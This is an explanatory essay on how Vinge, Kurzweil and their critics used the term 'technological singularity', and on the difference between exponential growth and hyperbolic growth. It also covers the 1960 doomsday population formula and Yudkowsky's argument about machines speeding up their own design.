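# The misconception that the technological singularity means infinite progress

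## What Vinge meant by "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which technology creates intelligence greater than that of humans, after which existing models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science fiction writer, began to use the term in this sense in 1982 and set out the idea at length in a 1993 paper. Many people instead take the term to mean that technological progress will become infinite, usually because a growth curve turns vertical on a particular date.

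Vinge claimed that people today could not understand, or could understand much less well, a world in which superhuman minds drive progress. In 1998 he told three critics in writing that his singularity did not require anything to become infinite, and he admitted to one of them that the word suggests otherwise. He repeated the denial on lecture slides in 2005. A limit on growth does not refute his claim about understanding, though that claim has other problems.

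### Singularities in mathematics and physics

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function is undefined or loses a regularity such as smoothness. Sometimes the function goes to infinity there, as 1/(t₀ − t) does when time t approaches a fixed date t₀. If t₀ is 10, the formula gives 1 when t is 9, 10 when t is 9.9, and 100 when t is 9.99. It exceeds any given number before t reaches 10, and at 10 it is undefined because the denominator is zero.

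The absolute value function, |x|, has a singularity at zero, though nothing becomes infinite there. The function turns negative numbers positive and leaves the others alone, so its graph is a V with its point at zero. The slope is −1 on the left arm and +1 on the right, and it is undefined at the point, where the function's value is 0. The straight line that fits the left arm perfectly fails to the right of zero. Someone who knew only the left arm and extended it would expect −3 at x = 3, where the true value is 3.

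In physics, the word is best known from black holes, which have two features that are easy to confuse. The singularity is at the centre, where general relativity, the standard theory of gravity, predicts infinite density. The event horizon is a boundary further out, and no signal from inside it can reach an outside observer. General relativity still gives finite answers at the horizon and fails only at the centre.

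Physicists do not usually take the infinite density literally. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) compared it to an early model of the atom in which electrons circled the nucleus like planets. Calculations showed that these electrons would lose energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending at zero distance and infinite attraction. Physicists replaced the model with quantum theory rather than conclude that atoms were singularities. Hut regards talk of a technological singularity as a misuse of the term because it extends exponential trends beyond the range in which they hold. This criticism is fair against anyone who expects infinite technology, but Vinge's usage is closer to the one Hut recommends, in which a singularity marks the point where a theory stops working.

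The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is less careful. It defines a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity, which covers 1/(t₀ − t) but not |x|.

### From von Neumann to the 1993 paper

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled talking with his friend von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

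In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. A point where the function's size just grows to infinity is called a pole. Ulam did not say whether he or von Neumann had the technical sense in mind. But on the next page he described von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Singularities are the places where that procedure can break down. If the two phrases are connected, the "singularity" was a limit on extrapolating from the past.

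In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism that Ulam's sentence lacks. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His passage describes a feedback loop but gives no growth rate, and an explosion in the ordinary sense is finite.

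Vinge connected the word "singularity" with superhuman AI on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. He said that human-level AI would shake the world, and that whatever followed superhuman AI would be unintelligible. In the interview *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he said the term was probably the only thing he added that day. He used it again in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Once people created intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His immediate worry as a writer was that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible. He thought a writer who wanted to go more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between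 to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge's fiction of the mid-1980s contains a plainer definition, which Stewart Brand quoted in *The Singularity*, a chapter of his book *The Clock of the Long Now*. The characters call the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and add that these new models are beyond human intelligence.

Vinge made the full argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) begins with four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Links between humans and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, which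 had improved steadily for decades. Based on this trend, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tries out changes in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. They would also build still more intelligent machines, each in less time than the last. He concluded that this was a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

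Vinge gave no formula for growth that reaches infinity, though several phrases in the paper can be read as predicting infinite progress. He wrote that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. But exponential growth, taken literally, has a constant doubling time and is finite at every date. His remark about ever shorter time scales is closer to the popular idea, because a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity rises is characteristic of hyperbolic growth, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Vinge's range of years was for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and he also described a future in which it never arrives, because designers cannot manage the complexity and hardware progress levels off.

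Vinge thought the kind of mind mattered more than its speed. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", while strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the gap, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever add up to a human insight.

### Centre, wall and horizon

In 1983 Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, and in 1993 he wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, an image that is easy to misattribute to Vinge.

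Vinge did discuss the horizon later, mostly when other people raised it. In September 1998, some members of an email discussion preferred "horizon" to "singularity", and Vinge (1998) defended his original word in *Singularity*, a message to the group. Ten years later, an interviewer raised the "event horizon interpretation". This time Vinge accepted the phrase and said he favoured the interpretation more strongly than most people, according to the transcript that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. In the 2012 interview, he explained the word "singularity" by how few types of information anyone can get out of a black hole, which has more to do with the horizon than with the centre.

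Vinge's account of the metaphor changed over thirty years. In the 1983 column, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole because both were impenetrable. He made no use of the infinite density that general relativity predicts there, though a reader could reasonably have thought of it.

### The denials of 1998 and 2005

The clearest evidence comes from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised and described in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open email discussion followed from 6 to 20 September.

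Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. Such a term acts like friction in an equation and keeps the quantity finite. Benford meant that nothing in real life works perfectly. His objection would refute a claim that something literally becomes infinite, but Vinge accepted it without changing his own claim, explaining that "my version of a singularity does not imply that anything become 'infinite'".

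Vinge explained his choice of the word "singularity" to the writer Damien Broderick. He had borrowed it from general relativity, which took it from mathematics, to name a point at which "a smooth simple model fails" and only a more complicated one will work. The function |x| at zero is an example. Vinge repeated that he was not claiming that anything becomes infinite.

Peter McCluskey, another commentator, thought the term's mathematical connotations encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect an abrupt jump when they should expect an S-shaped curve. He suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably that "it implies that something is going infinite, which I certainly did not mean". He liked McCluskey's alternative, apart from its religious overtones. Vinge also told Damien Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to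 compute effectively with infinite numbers, though this no longer seemed starkly impossible to him.

Seven years later, the denial was a standard part of Vinge's lectures. In April, *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) included the line "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite" among his reasons for the name. In September, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) repeated the line below the positive half of the definition, which describes a singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost".

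All of these statements come at least fifteen years after the *Omni* column, so Vinge could in principle have revised his meaning and presented the revision as the original. The earlier texts make that unlikely, because the definition in his 1980s fiction and the central sentence of the 1993 paper are both about models that fail, and the 1998 explanation matches them closely. In 1998 he conceded only that he had chosen a misleading word.

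### Speed as a side effect

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in the same debate that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three things: *verticality* (extremely fast technological development), *superintelligence* (the creation of minds greater than human ones) and *unpredictability* (the claim that nobody can know what lies beyond). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. It was therefore unclear whether a singularity would have occurred if superintelligence arrived and progress became very fast, but the results turned out to be predictable.

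Vinge answered that verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". The infinite reading rests almost entirely on verticality, so it falls outside his definition. To support the side effect's plausibility, he repeated his 1993 comparison, which moved from natural selection to human thought to faster machines. He expected the speedup to have "the appearance" of verticality compared with the human period. Any process that runs thousands of times faster than its predecessor looks vertical on a graph scaled to the slower one, even if it is finite.

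Vinge also allowed that the transition could be slow. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint of the 1993 paper with notes from 2003, distinguishes a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours from a soft takeoff of decades, perhaps more than a century. Both count as the singularity, though a curve that rises over a century is far from vertical. But in *Singularity*, a message of 16 September 1998, Vinge (1998) ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all.

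Hanson thought this expectation of speed was the weakest part of the case. He observed that most people would grant that humanity's descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected something comparable within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, read the argument as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Hal Finney, a programmer in the discussion, replied that computers might have to pass some threshold of power before they mattered. Hanson's objections are good reasons to doubt a takeoff within days, but they do not show that superhuman minds would be easy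 to understand.

### Whether the future would be unknowable

Vinge claimed that present-day humans could not understand the world after the singularity, and he relied mainly on an analogy to support this. In the 2012 interview, he said that a time traveller could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Present-day humans would be in the goldfish's position if someone tried to explain the post-singularity world to them.

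Hanson denied that every creature is baffled by those much more intelligent than itself. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and a growing science of minds, so they can reason about minds more capable than their own, at least in outline. He expected the future to be somewhat harder to predict than before, but not impossible to predict. He also thought that calling it "unknowable" did practical harm, because it stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Bostrom similarly worried that if nothing could be known about the later world, nobody would have a reason to try to make it a good one.

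Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Similarly, people can judge some futures more probable than others, and physics rules a few out. Sending signals faster than light appears to be impossible for any mind. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. A superintelligence would face such limits too, and humans can discover them in advance.

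Finney challenged the analogy by noting that even insects cope with humans rather well on their own terms. A butterfly treats a large animal as a possible threat and flies off, and this crude model works. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

Vinge conceded a good deal. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" on the other side, and he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. He also described a possible superhuman whose conscious part is no deeper than a person's but whose underlying machinery gives it extraordinarily good intuition. He defended a weaker claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

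This milder claim survives the objections, since one can know that a superhuman mind will obey the speed-of-light limit and still not understand what it is doing, but it is also much less striking. Hanson was mostly satisfied with the new wording at first, but by the middle of the discussion he had decided that Vinge meant little more than that superhumans would bring big changes. Vinge never quite gave up the strong version. He wrote in 1998 that his intuition still supported it, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

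Whether the singularity is unintelligible depends on the observer, whereas a point where a formula gives infinity is the same for everyone who uses the formula. At the 1982 conference, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said the change would be smooth and quite clear to a participant whose own intelligence was rising, and he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge granted in 1998 that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon that recedes as they advance. He kept his own word partly because he doubted that they would still be the same person. An embryo becomes a child by continuous growth, he argued, yet it seems wrong to say that the embryo has merely moved its horizon. In 2008 he told Orban that the unintelligibility he had predicted "may be a moot point" if people become smarter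 along the way.

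## Kurzweil's singularity: finite growth with a date

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil tied the singularity to a growth curve and a single year. Vinge had treated rapid change as a side effect of superhuman intelligence, but Kurzweil made it part of the definition. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected growth rates to become so steep before 2050 that they would "appear essentially vertical", but added that, from a strictly mathematical perspective, they "will still be finite".

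Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines, and he thinks the change would look like a rupture in history only to people who had not enhanced themselves. On his account, computers first match the human brain and then improve their own design faster and faster. Meanwhile, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels connect neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's mind stays the same size while the machine part keeps growing, so most human thinking is eventually nonbiological. Kurzweil still calls the result a human civilisation. Vinge had listed close links between people and computers as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, but Kurzweil made the merger central to his account.

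### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil attributes the speed to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. An evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage tends to take less time than the last. Computers, for example, help engineers design better computers. He applies the law to biology as well as technology. By his count, the first complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer.

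In 2005 Kurzweil claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts", which are changes in the basic technical approach, doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology, including the amount of computing a dollar buys, doubles about every year. He also argued that the yearly doubling speeds up over time because cheaper computing attracts more investment. For example, the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. Kurzweil calls this acceleration "double" exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

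Kurzweil used the paradigm-shift rate to estimate that the twentieth century contained about 20 years of progress at the year-2000 pace, and that the twenty-first would contain on the order of 20,000. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000, which is close enough for a rough estimate, and both figures are finite.

### Why exponential growth never reaches infinity

A quantity that doubles every year is 2ᵗ times its starting size after t years. After 10 years it is about a thousand times larger, and after 40 years about 1.1 trillion times larger. After 100 years the multiple is a 31-digit number. The quantity is still finite at any date, however late, because it started finite and has doubled only a finite number of times.

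Double exponential growth is much faster, but it also stays finite at every date. Suppose a quantity starts at 2 and squares itself every year. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has 309 digits. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. But it still doubles only 1,023 times in ten years. To reach infinity at a fixed date, a quantity must double infinitely many times before then, as in hyperbolic growth, and a shrinking doubling time alone does not guarantee that.

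### The "knee" of the curve

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that several trends were nearing the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because where it appears to bend depends on the range of the graph. On a graph of 2ᵗ that covers ten years, the vertical axis reaches 1,024 and the line appears to start rising at around year six. On one that covers twenty years, the axis reaches 1,048,576 and the line appears to start rising at around year sixteen. Year ten, the steepest point on the first graph, is at about a thousandth of the full height on the second and looks flat. The knee always appears a few doublings before the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

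Kurzweil's date for the knee of the curve has moved later. In 2005, he said the trends were just reaching it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that society had entered the sharply steepening part of the curve in the early 2020s.

Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads is a better version of the idea. The owner of a lake sees that lily pads cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday for a few weeks. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings are enough to cover the whole lake and kill the fish. The sudden change is real here because the growth can be measured against the lake's fixed size. The growth also ends when the pads fill the lake.

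### How Kurzweil reaches 2045

Kurzweil gets his date by comparing computer hardware with human brains. He estimates that a machine needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of one brain. For ten billion people, this comes to 10²⁶.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the remaining steps. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new hardware provides at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. That roughly equals the capacity of all human brains, but Kurzweil does not consider it a singularity because it does not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶ calculations per second and a trillion dollars buys 10³⁵, a billion times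 the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil places the singularity at this point.

Kurzweil's curve is finite before and after 2045 and does not change course that year, which is when production passes a level he chose. AI Impacts found no reason for choosing a factor of a billion, or for thinking that the events of the early 2030s would not amount to a profound transformation. It also pointed out that the calculation should count all the hardware in use, not just the hardware made in a year, though the two are probably similar if computers last only a few years. More importantly, AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil never compares progress in software with progress in hardware, though he argues that brain research will supply the necessary programs in time.

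The arithmetic also depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings, in roughly fifteen years. In published questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil said that doubling every year takes thirty years to produce a billionfold increase. Computing has improved more slowly since then. His 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, so a billionfold increase would take forty years, but he wrote in the same book that the singularity remained on schedule.

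Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed how much he expects intelligence to grow. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, March 2017) quotes him as saying that humans would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. His 2024 book says people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. In an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he predicted a millionfold expansion by the same year (MIT News, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*). A Hungarian report of September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, gives the same factor and date and notes that he stands by his old forecast. With yearly doubling, a millionfold increase comes ten years before a billionfold one, so the date should have moved if it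 came from the growth curve alone.

### The exchange with Kevin Kelly

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. He argued that an exponential curve looks the same from every point along it. Whenever someone plots the curve up to the present on an ordinary graph, it looks nearly vertical at the right-hand edge. He concluded that the singularity is always near and never arrives. When he reposted the essay twenty years later, Kelly called the singularity "an ongoing illusion".

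His main example was the chart "Countdown to Singularity" from Kurzweil's book. It plots major events in evolution and technology by how long ago they happened and how long it took until the next one, on logarithmic axes. The points fall near a straight line, so the gap after each event is roughly a fixed fraction of how long ago it happened. The published line stops some decades before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the gaps shrank towards zero, as though the singularity were happening at that moment. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due then.

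Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He explained that one can extend a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale for the quantity and an ordinary scale for time, provided that the underlying technologies can keep improving. His chart was meant to show only that change had accelerated. He was right about this, and Kelly was wrong to treat a straight line on two logarithmic axes as a sign of exponential growth. Because the chart measures time backward from the present, events cluster near whatever year its maker calls the present. Kurzweil had combined fifteen lists of events from different sources to show that the trend did not depend on his own selection. But the lists were all compiled by modern people, who may all have given too much weight to the recent past.

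Kurzweil accepted Kelly's central point that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same at every point on the curve, but he replied that its consequences differ along the way. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, the same eightfold growth, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, changed the world.

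He also said the name referred "not to a point of infinity, but rather to the event horizon" of a black hole. On this view, people can still reason about what lies beyond the singularity, as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole. Kurzweil was thus more confident than Vinge that people today could say something useful about the world after the singularity.

The Arpanet example is a good answer to Kelly because it measures growth against something outside the curve, just as the lily pads' growth is measured against the size of the lake. If the singularity means passing such a threshold, it can be near at one time and far away at another. But Kurzweil had also described the singularity in 2005 as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", and Kelly's argument refutes that description, because how vertical a phase looks depends on where the graph ends.

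### A name without a mathematical singularity

The physicist Richard Jones made a related objection in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. The exponential function at the heart of Kurzweil's argument has no singularity from which to borrow the name. If engineers make a device 20% better every year, the yearly improvement grows in absolute terms and the device never becomes infinitely good. For a true singularity, the percentage itself would have to keep rising without limit. (Even that is not sufficient, as double exponential growth shows.)

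Jones did not rule out such a rise, since people use technology to develop technology. But better tools speed up progress while harder problems slow it down, and it is unclear which effect will be larger. During the industrial revolution, progress sped up and then settled at a new, higher rate. Jones also doubted that one number could describe technological progress. Calculations per dollar could increase a trillionfold, for example, without anything else increasing as much. His doubt is a stronger objection to Kurzweil than the point about the name, because it also applies to finite forecasts.

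In his 2024 book, Kurzweil wrote that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor, that rates of change will not actually become infinite, and that exponential growth does not imply infinity. The metaphor, he explained, refers to people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their current intelligence. This is close to Vinge's usage, though Kurzweil expects people to enhance their minds fast enough to adapt.

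### How far Kurzweil invited the infinite reading

Kurzweil has rejected the infinite reading since his first book on the singularity, and his forecasts include limits. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he wrote that the singularity does not reach infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else measurable. He estimated the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ on some theories. He also expected the law of accelerating returns to hold only until intelligence had nearly saturated the matter and energy nearby, after which it would have to spread through space. If intelligence cannot travel faster than light, the volume it fills can grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

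Still, Kurzweil made the mistake easy to make. When he introduced the word in 2005, he defined a mathematical singularity as a value beyond any finite limit and illustrated it with a graph of 1/x rising towards infinity. He could have used a function that only has a corner, such as |x|. On the next page he wrote that technology would appear "to be expanding at infinite speed", and only then added that the growth rates remain finite. A reader who remembers the graph but forgets the qualification will expect the curve of progress to become vertical in 2045.

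One of Kurzweil's numerical illustrations has the same effect. He wrote that the world would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then do so again in only seven. A reader who keeps halving gets 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on, which adds up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite 28 years from 2000, in 2028. His actual rule, a rate that doubles every decade, gives steps of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These steps shrink more and more slowly and their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

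The epilogue blurs the distinction further. After giving his finite ceilings, Kurzweil speculated that a future intelligence might colonise other universes and so exceed any specific finite level, and he remarked that the same is true of singularities in mathematical functions. But it is also true of a savings jar that gains one coin a day for ever. The function 1/x is different because it passes every finite level before x reaches zero, whereas nothing in Kurzweil's forecast passes every finite level before a particular date.

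Even a careful reader can misunderstand Kurzweil. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book, describes his outlook as "blinding progress, forever" and refers to an "infinitely expanding" amount of computation. The reviewer may have meant this loosely, but the book's introduction says that the rates of change will not become infinite.

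## Models in which growth does reach infinity

Some growth formulas do reach infinity on a particular date, and one of them matched nearly two thousand years of human population estimates. The literal reading of "singularity" is therefore based on more than a misread graph.

### Hyperbolic growth

The simplest equation of this kind is dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), where dx/dt is the speed at which x grows, a is a positive constant, and b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on x. The growth rate is the speed divided by x, which is a·x^b. If b is zero, the rate is always a and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the rate rises with x and growth is hyperbolic.

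The blow-up date is easiest to find by tracking 1/x^b. Under the equation, 1/x^b falls by a constant amount, a·b, every year, so it reaches zero at a definite time. As it approaches zero, x grows without limit. If g is the initial growth rate, the blow-up occurs after 1/(b·g) years.

Suppose a quantity starts out growing at 3% a year and b is 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles. The formula reaches infinity after 1/0.03 years, or about 33. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4. Exponential growth at a constant 3% would multiply the quantity by only 2.7 in the same 33 years.

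A smaller b only delays the blow-up, which takes 333 years when b is 0.1. Johansen and Sornette (2001) pointed out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive power, however small, is enough to cause a blow-up. Kurzweil's double exponential growth stays finite because its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity, and a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power.

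### The population formula of 1960

The best-known example is *Doomsday* (1960), a paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans might be different. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards and may grow at a higher rate.

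They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population covering the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where N is the number of people and t is the year. Its average error was about 7%. In the notation above, b is about 1.01. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t is 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. The paper's full title gave the date as Friday 13 November.

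For 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, close to the true figure of about 3 billion. It gives 179 billion a year before it reaches infinity and about 62 trillion the day before, or one person for every two square metres of land. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought technology would continue to provide enough food, and concluded that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

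Von Foerster and his coauthors did not mean the exact day seriously. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called it a joke in an interview with Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper gave the date an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, and its subtitle made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. They also ran the formula backwards to find when there had been only one human, and got 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began.

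How seriously they meant the rest is harder to judge. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) examined von Foerster's archive and noted that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. Von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter about the paper before learning that the letter was a joke. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, wrote in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster was using humour to show that static population models were hopeless and that humanity should act before limited resources forced it to. This fits the end of the paper, which calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady. The infinity was thus a warning about a trend that people could change. Some early coverage dropped the condition that the trend continue, as in Science News' headline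 *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

### Why population left the curve

A month before the predicted date, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The population had not grown as predicted, mainly because births fell. In 1960 women had five children on average, and there were 32 births a year for every 1,000 people. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, put the current figures at 2.2 children and 16 births. The population took 48 years to go from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion, so its doubling time had stopped shrinking.

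Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the paper recommended cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. That is close to what happened. By September 2026, the world's fertility was probably below replacement level, according to an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

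Writers disagree about when the formula failed, partly because the growth rate began to fall long before the total population dropped below the curve. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dated the break to 1961, while MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections became inaccurate only around 1993. Johansen and Sornette put the peak of the growth rate in 1970, at 2.1% a year. The population was then above the curve, and in 1974 it reached 4 billion when the formula gave only 3.5 billion, so it took years of slower growth to fall below. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. A hyperbolic formula can thus give good totals for two decades after the growth process has changed.

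Alexander connected the failure to economic growth. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more inventions. The world economy's doubling time also shrank until about 1960, then stopped shrinking. Alexander's explanation is that extra wealth no longer produced more inventors. Industry instead made machines such as tractors, which cannot invent anything. He speculated that AI could restore this feedback, because money would buy more AI researchers and their discoveries would make more money. He still expected some other bottleneck to stop growth before it reached infinity.

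### Machines that speed up their own design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had described a faster version of this loop in his essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). He started from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years and supposed that AIs as capable as humans do the design work. After two years, their speed doubles. They now do two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year and the one after that takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, by which point the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

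The sum is correct, but the later doublings require extraordinary engineering. The eleventh takes about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute, including the time to make the new hardware. The argument also assumes that no step has to wait for a slower process, such as manufacturing or a physical experiment, and that each doubling needs the same amount of thinking as the last.

Robin Hanson challenged the last assumption in his 1998 criticism of Vinge, arguing that improvements get harder as the process goes on. This prevents infinite growth only if difficulty rises at least as fast as speed. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much thinking as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years and so on. These add up to eight years, so growth still reaches infinity, only later. If each doubling needs twice as much thinking, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra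 speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If each needs more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last.

### What the modellers take the infinity to mean

Johansen and Sornette revisited the population data in 2001 and added world economic output and several stock market indices. They argued that all of them had grown faster than exponentially and pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. This agreement depended partly on which fits they chose. A simple hyperbolic fit put the date for population at 2078, and they got an earlier date by adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. For the Dow Jones index of American shares, they discarded most of their fits because the values looked implausible. Their preferred fit had the index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it first closed above 36,000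 in November 2021.

Johansen and Sornette did not expect an infinite population. They wrote that singularities are mathematical idealisations and "are not present in reality", but that they foreshadow a change of regime. Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In an idealised equation, the coin wobbles faster and faster as it settles, making infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up in much the same way until friction stops it. They took the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition. Their theory is hard to refute because both acceleration and slowdown count in its favour.

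Their paper also contains a formula in which the rate of growth becomes infinite at the critical date but the quantity itself stays finite. The curve rises to a height of about 2.7, where it becomes vertical.

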